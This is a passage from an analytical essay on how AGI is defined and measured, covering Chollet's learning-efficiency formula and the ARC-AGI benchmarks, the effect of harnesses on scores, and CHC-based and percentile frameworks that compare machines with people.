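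Majumdar's theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. He argues that a machine fails the robustness requirement if any permitted change to the tasks, such as rewording them, ever makes it perform much worse. This follows only if the requirement allows no exceptions, but his version allows some.

Majumdar claims that no computer program, including the machine itself, can reliably certify that a machine is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a property that some programs have and others lack. This is because programs may run for ever, and an examiner can't always tell whether a program that hasn't answered yet ever will. But Majumdar's definition includes a budget. If there are 1,000 tasks and a machine has at most an hour for each, an examiner can run it on all of them in 1,000 hours, so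 Rice's theorem probably doesn't apply. Even where it does apply, it rules out only a method that is right about every program, and an examiner could still reach a correct verdict on a particular one.

Another of the theorems is that no finite exam can determine, for every possible mix of tasks, whether a machine is AGI. That is true of borderline cases, since no reasonable number of questions will distinguish a machine that fails 4.99 per cent of tasks from one that fails 5.01 per cent. But a few hundred questions are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

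Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks and how to evaluate them. That is a fair criticism of many public predictions, but it applies much less to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which specified the occupations, the share of tasks, the standard of performance and the cost.

### Who chooses the environments

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing particular environments by including all the computable ones, but they must still choose a reference machine, and that choice can determine which agent scores highest. A practical test also requires choosing a sample of environments. Most randomly generated environments would resemble nothing people care about, and a machine could do well in them without being useful in a hospital, for example.

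Ng defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of it. For instance, a program is intelligent with respect to pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli if a chosen group of judges can't reliably distinguish its pictures from the studio's. The definition applies to any species, and Ng mentions pigeons that learned within a month to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95 per cent accuracy. But somebody has to pick the concept and the judges, and Ng says that concepts become common partly because they meet human needs. If the concept is human conversation and the judges are people, the definition becomes the Turing test.

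Universal intelligence also has no natural threshold for AGI. It scores every agent from 0 to 1, and nothing in the mathematics makes 0.3 more significant than 0.2. The obvious way to choose a threshold is to measure how people score, which would bring back all the questions about which people to test and under what conditions.

A definition of intelligence can use human performance to set the pass mark or human needs to decide which tasks matter, and it is easier to remove people from the first role than from the second. An examiner could require a machine to find a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, or a vaccine that prevents every strain of malaria. These tasks matter because of what people need, but the examiner can judge the results by measuring the water or counting infections, without comparing them with human performance.

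## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, based both the tasks and the standard on human abilities. But he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, whereas most earlier definitions were based on how well it performs.

### Buying skill

Chollet objects to tests of skill because a developer can get a high score by building knowledge of the task into the machine or by training it on enormous amounts of data. Deep Blue's programmers built in knowledge of chess. OpenAI relied on data for OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It beat top human players, but only in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

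As an extreme case, Chollet imagines a table that stores a good move for a huge number of situations. In a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would fail in any situation very different from those stored.

People overrate such machines because they judge them as they would a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn many other things. In 1973, Newell expected a chess machine to need planning and several kinds of learning, because human players do, but Deep Blue won without most of these abilities.

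This is also Chollet's answer to the complaint that critics change the standard whenever a machine succeeds. He thinks the intelligence belonged to the researchers who worked out how to build the machine, just as Block credited his lookup machine's puns to the team that wrote them.

### The formula

Chollet's measure depends on three quantities besides skill. Priors are what a system knows about a task before it starts. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system could have learned from practice. In symbols:

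I = average over all tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], adding up over every course of training C that succeeds

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks |
| θ (theta) | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω (omega) | How much the examiner values reaching that level |
| C | A course of training that brings the system to level θ |
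| p(C) | The probability of that course of training |
| GD | The share of a good solution that is missing from both the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice |
| P | The share of the solution that the system knows at the start |
| E | The new, relevant information the system receives, relative to the size of the solution |

Suppose two learners take up a card game and both end up winning 60 per cent of their games. For each of them, P is 0.2, GD is 0.6, success is certain and ω × θ is 1. The quick learner's experience is 0.4, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4), which is 1. The slow learner has to repeat the same lessons several times, which brings its experience to 1.0 and its score to 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5. They would score equally on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the quick learner is twice as intelligent at this task.

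A program whose author had built in 90 per cent of a winning strategy would score much lower. Its P would be 0.9, and its GD could be at most 0.1 because so little of the solution would be missing. If it acquired the rest from experience worth 0.1, it would score no more than 0.1, even if it won just as often. Aguilera Briones (2026) concludes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that definitions based on performance and on efficiency measure different quantities, so they can't serve as two estimates of the same one.

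Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either. But he disagrees with them about simplicity. If the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also passes the test, the generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

He gives an example in which the simplest rule fails. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule is to answer "true" for any number above zero, but the next number, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. The example doesn't show that the simplest rule usually fails. If −0.1 had been "false", the simple rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

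### Why people set the standard

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on a single scale and calls a human frame of reference "necessary". He starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learner outperforms any other on average across all possible problems. Every learner, including a person, must therefore be specialised to some extent.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can do things human bodies didn't evolve for, such as swimming across a lake or climbing Everest, but can't survive on the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods a computer could use. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a specified range of tasks, and that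 the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present is tasks relevant to people.

Chollet also wants people and machines to start with similar knowledge. He relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about what people are born with. It holds that babies expect objects to hold together and keep existing, expect some things to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry. A fair test would require no other knowledge, so it couldn't use words, arrows or pictures of cats. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled exactly which knowledge is innate.

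Chollet concludes more from the theorem than it supports. It shows that a measure has to favour some problems over others, as Legg and Hutter's already does, but not that the favoured problems have to be human ones. His practical argument is better, since researchers do know far more about human tasks than about any others. But this is only a reason to build a test of human tasks first, and gives no reason to think that general intelligence is human. Chollet accepts that machines could one day learn a broader range of tasks than people can, which a test made up of tasks that people can solve wouldn't detect.

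*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning skills efficiently, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. An elderly doctor may be slow to learn a new computer system and still be brilliant at diagnosis. Most people would call her intelligent for what she can do now, whereas Chollet would ask how much study and practice her skill had taken.

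### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 handmade puzzles, 200 of which he kept private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and its matching output grid, in up to ten colours. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to draw the output with every square correct.

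In one puzzle, each input grid contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the output, the red shape has moved in a straight line until it touches the blue one. The solver isn't given this rule and has to work it out by seeing the coloured squares as objects and noticing that contact stops the movement, the kind of understanding that Core Knowledge covers.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on ARC. Two people who later tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests, says the benchmark showed exactly when AI systems that reason before they answer first appeared.

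Now that ARC-AGI-1 is nearly solved, *PotARCin* (2026) uses it to test whether a model that produces the right answer has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. The score alone doesn't show this, nor does it show efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, compared systems' costs and found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

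ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two of them solved. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not that most people can, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed to solve could still qualify.

The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85 per cent and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. Entries must run on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents write small programs that turn the input grids into the outputs, and test them on the examples. Chollet suggested a similar method in 2019. Frieder's system scored 87.22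 per cent on the public leaderboard, which he attributes to many design and training choices rather than a single decisive one.

### Games without instructions

Chollet listed several weaknesses of his first test, including that it marked each answer only as right or wrong, so the score didn't measure how much experience a solver had needed. He suggested letting solvers try answers and counting how much feedback they used. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, does something similar with simple video games.

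Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a machine playing an ARC-AGI-3 game receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to experiment to find out what the game is about.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. To score 100 per cent, a player must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

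In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the organisers' records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Testers who gave up on a level scored nothing for it, but their failures didn't affect the baseline.

Machines started far below that. The best score at launch was 0.51 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table gives percentage scores under the organisers' standard set-up and with an adapter that lets a model keep its reasoning between moves. The last three rows are from results published in December 2026.

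| Model | Standard set-up | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in a run with the adapter that scored 98.6 per cent, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. It recorded where objects were and which actions to take next in a shorthand it had made up. Once a leading model works out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

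By this count, Astra needs less experience of a new game than people do. This alone doesn't rank it above people on Chollet's formula, because the formula also counts priors. Astra had learned from a vast amount of data before it saw the first game, and nobody has measured how much of that data was relevant. The models also have a disadvantage, because they receive each frame as text while people see a picture of the game.

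### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls its memory and tools. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness affects scores. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history, the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

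For Astra, the gap was widest at OpenAI's low reasoning-effort setting, where it scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98 per cent with the adapter. Memory also reduced the cost at the maximum setting, from $26,098 for the standard run to $17,332 for the adapter run.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, and the organisers believe a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it, which is more useful to a customer. Burnell and colleagues' rule of testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, is also a reason to use the adapter.

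Neither the 62.7 per cent score nor the 99.9 per cent score measures the model alone, because a model can't play without some harness. The standard harness is the same for every model, but it may handicap some more than others. Gemini 4 Argon scores more than 30 points below Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness, and gains nearly 48 points from an adapter. Without an adapter score for Fable, it's unclear how much of its lead comes from coping better with poor memory.

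A harness can supply a method as well as memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built one called Schema that makes a model write out each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Using Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, with a second attempt at games where it had done poorly. Schema left the model unchanged but gave it a good, human-designed method for working out unfamiliar games. On Chollet's reasoning, that method is one of the system's priors, and its designers deserve part of the credit. An adapter that preserves only the model's own thoughts adds no such knowledge, so Astra's 99.9 per cent is better evidence of its ability to learn than the same score with Schema would be.

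### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is not the case when learning to manage a restaurant or calm an angry customer. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

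In 2019, Chollet suggested that a machine that solved his puzzles as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. His evidence was that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. But he had warned against this kind of inference about chess, because skill at chess goes with many other abilities in people but turned out not to in machines. He called the suggestion highly speculative and said it might prove completely wrong.

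The results so far are mixed. Faisal reports that the organisers see the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration, in AI's recent mathematical proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

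Low scores are hard to interpret as well. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current machines, so machines will do badly on each new version at first, however capable they are in other ways. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 per cent to 99.9 per cent in about six months, which would have been very hard to predict from the first result.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can both apply known ideas and come up with new ones. This test may be harder to calibrate against people. Members of the public attempted about nine of the ARC-AGI-3 games in a 90-minute session, but few are likely to invent something in that time.

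## Human cognitive tests as the definition of AGI

Chollet's puzzles and games mostly test how well a solver learns something new. Psychologists test people on a much wider range of abilities, including memory, vocabulary, arithmetic and speed as well as reasoning. Three frameworks from 2023 to 2026 compare machines with people across a similarly wide range, and one gives the result as a percentage of AGI.

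### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test, Searle's strong AI and OpenAI's charter, before creating their grid of breadth against level. They drew six principles from the review. Three of these are that a definition should measure abilities instead of inner workings, cover both breadth and level, and use mental tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help.

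The other three principles are more practical. A system should qualify once someone shows that it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it, because laws or ethical objections might prevent its use. Testers should choose tasks that people value outside the laboratory, even if these are hard to grade automatically. A definition should also include stages on the way to AGI, like the car industry's levels of driving automation.

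A scale with several levels can include competing definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, that the chatbots of 2023 were already general enough to count as AGI, at the Emerging level. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the 99th percentile, a level they first called Virtuoso and now call Exceptional. Most other definitions go at Competent, the level of the median skilled adult. These include AI executive Mustafa Suleyman's test, which requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. That placement looks far too low, since hardly any skilled adult could pass the test.

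To earn a level, a system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots Emerging overall. Competent is a demanding standard because each task is judged against the adults skilled at it, and no single person matches the median translator, accountant and radiologist at their own work.

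Nobody can apply the grid precisely yet. Morris and colleagues call their own placements approximate and say that precise ones would need a standard set of tasks, which they don't supply.

### Where the ten areas come from

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply a list of tasks. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To specify these abilities, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they consider the best-supported model of human intelligence.

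CHC comes from factor analysis. Suppose a psychologist gives 1,000 adults twenty short tests. People who do well on one will tend to do well on the rest, and some scores will correlate especially strongly. For example, someone who can imagine how an object looks from behind can usually predict how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the pattern of correlations. One factor might account for the correlation between the two tests about shapes, and the psychologist might name it visual processing.

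CHC draws on more than a century of such studies and arranges abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as visual processing and short-term memory, and below those are dozens of narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, at least loosely.

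Hendrycks and colleagues define ten areas based on the broad abilities and weight each at 10 per cent, so a total of 100 per cent means AGI. They leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
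|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
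| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
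| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025. At least 12 of the 30 points between their scores come from GPT-5's ability to handle pictures and sound. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed scored zero for vision and hearing because it couldn't take in images or audio.

Both models scored zero for storing memories because training had fixed their knowledge. They could refer back to what the user had said earlier in a conversation, but they carried nothing over to the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and think it may be the biggest obstacle to AGI.

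The score in each area is capped at full marks, so superhuman ability adds nothing beyond that. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people, which earned it three points for speed. It got none for the other seven speed tests, which include reaction time and control of a mouse pointer. The total therefore measures how much of the range of human abilities a machine covers, and is a poor guide to how powerful the machine is.

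Hendrycks and colleagues describe the framework's tasks and give some examples, but leave graders to use the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't reach 100 per cent just by training a model on one particular set of questions. But different graders may reach different totals, so 57 per cent is less exact than it looks. Aguilera Briones adds that it is unclear from the definition whether a machine need only do each task when prompted or must also know when to do it unasked.

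### Scores for newer models

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model* still relied on their published scores in November. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5 when working as an agent, especially on memory, but highly doubts that it would get full marks. Todd also suspects that full marks wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

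*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the framework's contributors, examines the areas where GPT-5 lost marks. On a test of obscure facts, for example, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions. Anthropic's models did so much less often, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the first models that reasoned before answering.

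Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A later note on a reposted copy of Khoja and Hiscott's article says that newer models have made him more confident. A model needs more than half the marks for storing memories to score above 95 per cent, so the forecast depends on the breakthrough.

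### Nine full marks and a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a machine with full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories would score 90 per cent, but its amnesia would severely limit it. A human assistant who forgot every meeting by the next morning would be less than 90 per cent as useful as an ordinary one.

The machine gets 90 per cent because adding up the areas lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes stricter ways of combining them. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the whole result zero. It belongs to a family of averages with the formula:

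M = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one area, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily. As p falls further, M approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

The table shows the results, in per cent, for a machine that has full marks in nine areas and improves in the tenth.

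| Tenth area | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |

The missing ability barely lowers the ordinary average. The geometric mean, by contrast, is too sensitive near zero. It jumps from 0 to 63 per cent when the machine goes from remembering nothing to remembering one thing in a hundred, although the machine would still be almost useless as an assistant.

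This sensitivity affects Fourati's own figures. A zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth and gets 16 per cent for GPT-5. The result would be about 31 per cent with one thousandth and about 4 per cent with one trillionth, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which number to use.

Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. Fourati supports this by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24 per cent than to the original total. But the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 were chosen because they were hard for machines, so a low score there is weak evidence that a low overall score is right.

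Strict averages also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of these parts, GPT-5's score for hearing falls from 60 per cent to almost nothing. A strict average would also give a deaf mathematician zero for hearing and therefore zero overall, which can't be right for a measure of general intelligence.

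A less erratic solution is to require a minimum in each area. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of tests and sets a threshold for each. Someone still has to justify the thresholds, but an employer could at least understand one such as "remembers a client's instructions for a month".

The weights are also a choice. Psychologists developed CHC to describe human abilities, and it gives no reason to count each area as a tenth of AGI. In the list of 16 broad abilities, storing and retrieving long-term memories are one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them and averaged the resulting nine areas, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half the total to sensing and movement, so a machine that reasoned perfectly but could neither sense nor move would score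 50 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. Their definition of AGI does not depend on the weights or the type of average, because it requires full marks on all ten, which gives a total of 100 per cent in every case. The choice affects only the percentage given to a machine that falls short.

### Measuring unevenness

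Researchers call a model's profile jagged when it is far above human level in some areas and below it in others. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with a z-score for each task. The z-score is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of 0 means the model matches the human average, and 1 means it scores higher than about 84 per cent of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

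Morris and colleagues then cap the z-scores, for example at 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't dominate the others. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores. They illustrate it with two tasks, the AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Human entrants in the AIME averaged 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99.

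| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is both better and less jagged, because it improved most on the task where its predecessor was weak.

The example mixes two reference groups. People who enter the AIME are unusually good at mathematics, while the people who tried the puzzles were not experts. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so comparing the models with ordinary adults would probably raise both to the cap of 3 in mathematics. The index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then rise from 1.50 to about 2.

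People are uneven too. Someone one standard deviation above average in mathematics and one below in visual puzzles would have an index of 1.0, which is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Morris and colleagues use averages of many people as the baseline because they know individuals are uneven. An index above zero therefore doesn't show that a machine is more uneven than a typical person. To find that out, researchers would have to calculate the index for individual people.

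The cap hides differences above 3 standard deviations, a drawback Morris and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call the cap somewhat arbitrary. A machine that beat the human average by 3 standard deviations on one task and by 30 on another would score 3 on both and look perfectly even. A machine that was equally bad at everything would also have an index of 0, so the index is useful only alongside a measure of ability.

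For that measure, Morris and colleagues now describe AGI as a floor of general ability with spikes of higher ability above it. This is stricter than the 2023 grid, which requires a system to reach a given level on only most tasks. They also warn against tracking only the floor, because spikes in the right abilities could let a machine change society long before its floor was high enough for AGI. But they think this is less likely while the floor stays at the Emerging level, since a machine probably needs a minimum level of memory or planning to have much effect.

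### Comparing machines with a sample of people

Full marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework represent an idealised person who has mastered every area. Burnell and colleagues object that existing benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with how people actually perform. They would give the same tests to a large sample of adults.

Burnell and colleagues draw on intelligence testing, other parts of psychology and neuroscience for their list of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and internet connections, but they would measure it throughout.

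Their protocol has three stages. First, evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format, and range from easy to very hard for people. Evaluators should keep the questions private, and an independent organisation should check the questions and the results. Second, people with at least an upper secondary education do the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, evaluators calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

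The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall total, so evaluators don't have to decide how to weight attention against memory. They still have to combine several tests into one score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues also want them to report how uncertain each score is, partly because a model can give very different answers when asked the same question again.

A system above the median on all ten faculties would stand out among people, though Burnell and colleagues describe it as able to match at least half of the sample. If people's scores followed a bell curve and any two faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. The other ten would each fall below the median on at least one faculty, which Burnell and colleagues would count as a significant weakness in a machine.

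The framework has no results yet. Burnell and colleagues show profiles for three hypothetical systems and say that existing benchmarks aren't good enough to profile real ones. They find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

### Whether the tests measure the same ability in a machine

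Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists often test working memory by asking people to repeat a list of digits. The test is informative because people who can repeat long lists also tend to reason well. A voice recorder can repeat thousands of digits but can't reason, so researchers have to check separately whether the two abilities are linked in machines.

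To do that, they can run a factor analysis on a large group of models. In a 2024 study in the journal *Intelligence*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that language models' abilities are interrelated, as people's are. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it, along with other work, as showing that many AI systems' abilities correlate closely with the computing power used to train them. That suggests a mundane explanation for the correlations between abilities. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, almost every ability would correlate with every other, because the older children would do better at everything. Large and small models may differ in the same way.

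Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or only "achievement" (what a system has learned). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without consulting the psychologists who already had a definition of it. Even a strong general factor among models wouldn't show that their abilities divide into the same ten areas as people's.

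GPT-5's scores give some reason to doubt that they do. The model lost 43 points, including 10 for storing memories and 16 for visual processing, hearing, and the parts of working memory that involve pictures or sound. It got full marks for working memory with text. It also lost points for speed because it was slow with pictures and sound, and Khoja and Hiscott attribute most of its lost marks for reasoning to visual puzzles. A single weakness in perception therefore seems to have lowered its scores in five areas, which suggests that the kind of input may matter as much as the kind of thinking in a machine.

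Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the areas are interdependent in people too. Following a film, for instance, takes sight, hearing and working memory. That is true, but this interdependence makes the scores harder to interpret. A developer who read that GPT-5 was weak at reasoning might try to improve its logic when the problem was its processing of images.

Khoja and Hiscott describe evidence of this problem. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures, but they scored 15 to 40 points higher, and above most people, when given written descriptions. In another case, an engineer enlarged the grids in ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

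Giving everyone the same pictures can therefore be unfair to a machine. Examiners already adapt tests for people in similar situations, such as by giving a blind candidate a vocabulary test in braille. But giving the machine a written description instead can be unfair to people, because the writer has already decided which features of the picture matter. For example, a description that mentions a triangle turning clockwise reveals part of the answer.

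Machines also have an advantage in reading. A person has to see letters and separate them into words, while a language model receives text directly as data. Burnell and colleagues call this arguably an easier version of reading, and they propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. That is a sensible minimum for comprehension, even though the person and the model are doing different tasks.

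The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues propose rewording the questions or using similar ones, while Burnell and colleagues propose keeping them secret. Secrecy is the stronger protection, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a question is good, so Burnell and colleagues want an independent audit.

Researchers disagree about how to judge machines that pass a test by unusual means. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. A model might keep a whole month's conversation in its working memory because it can't store anything permanently, or search the internet because it can't reliably recall what it learned. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. A similar dispute arose over GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. In *Astra's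 AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the result to the software around the model.

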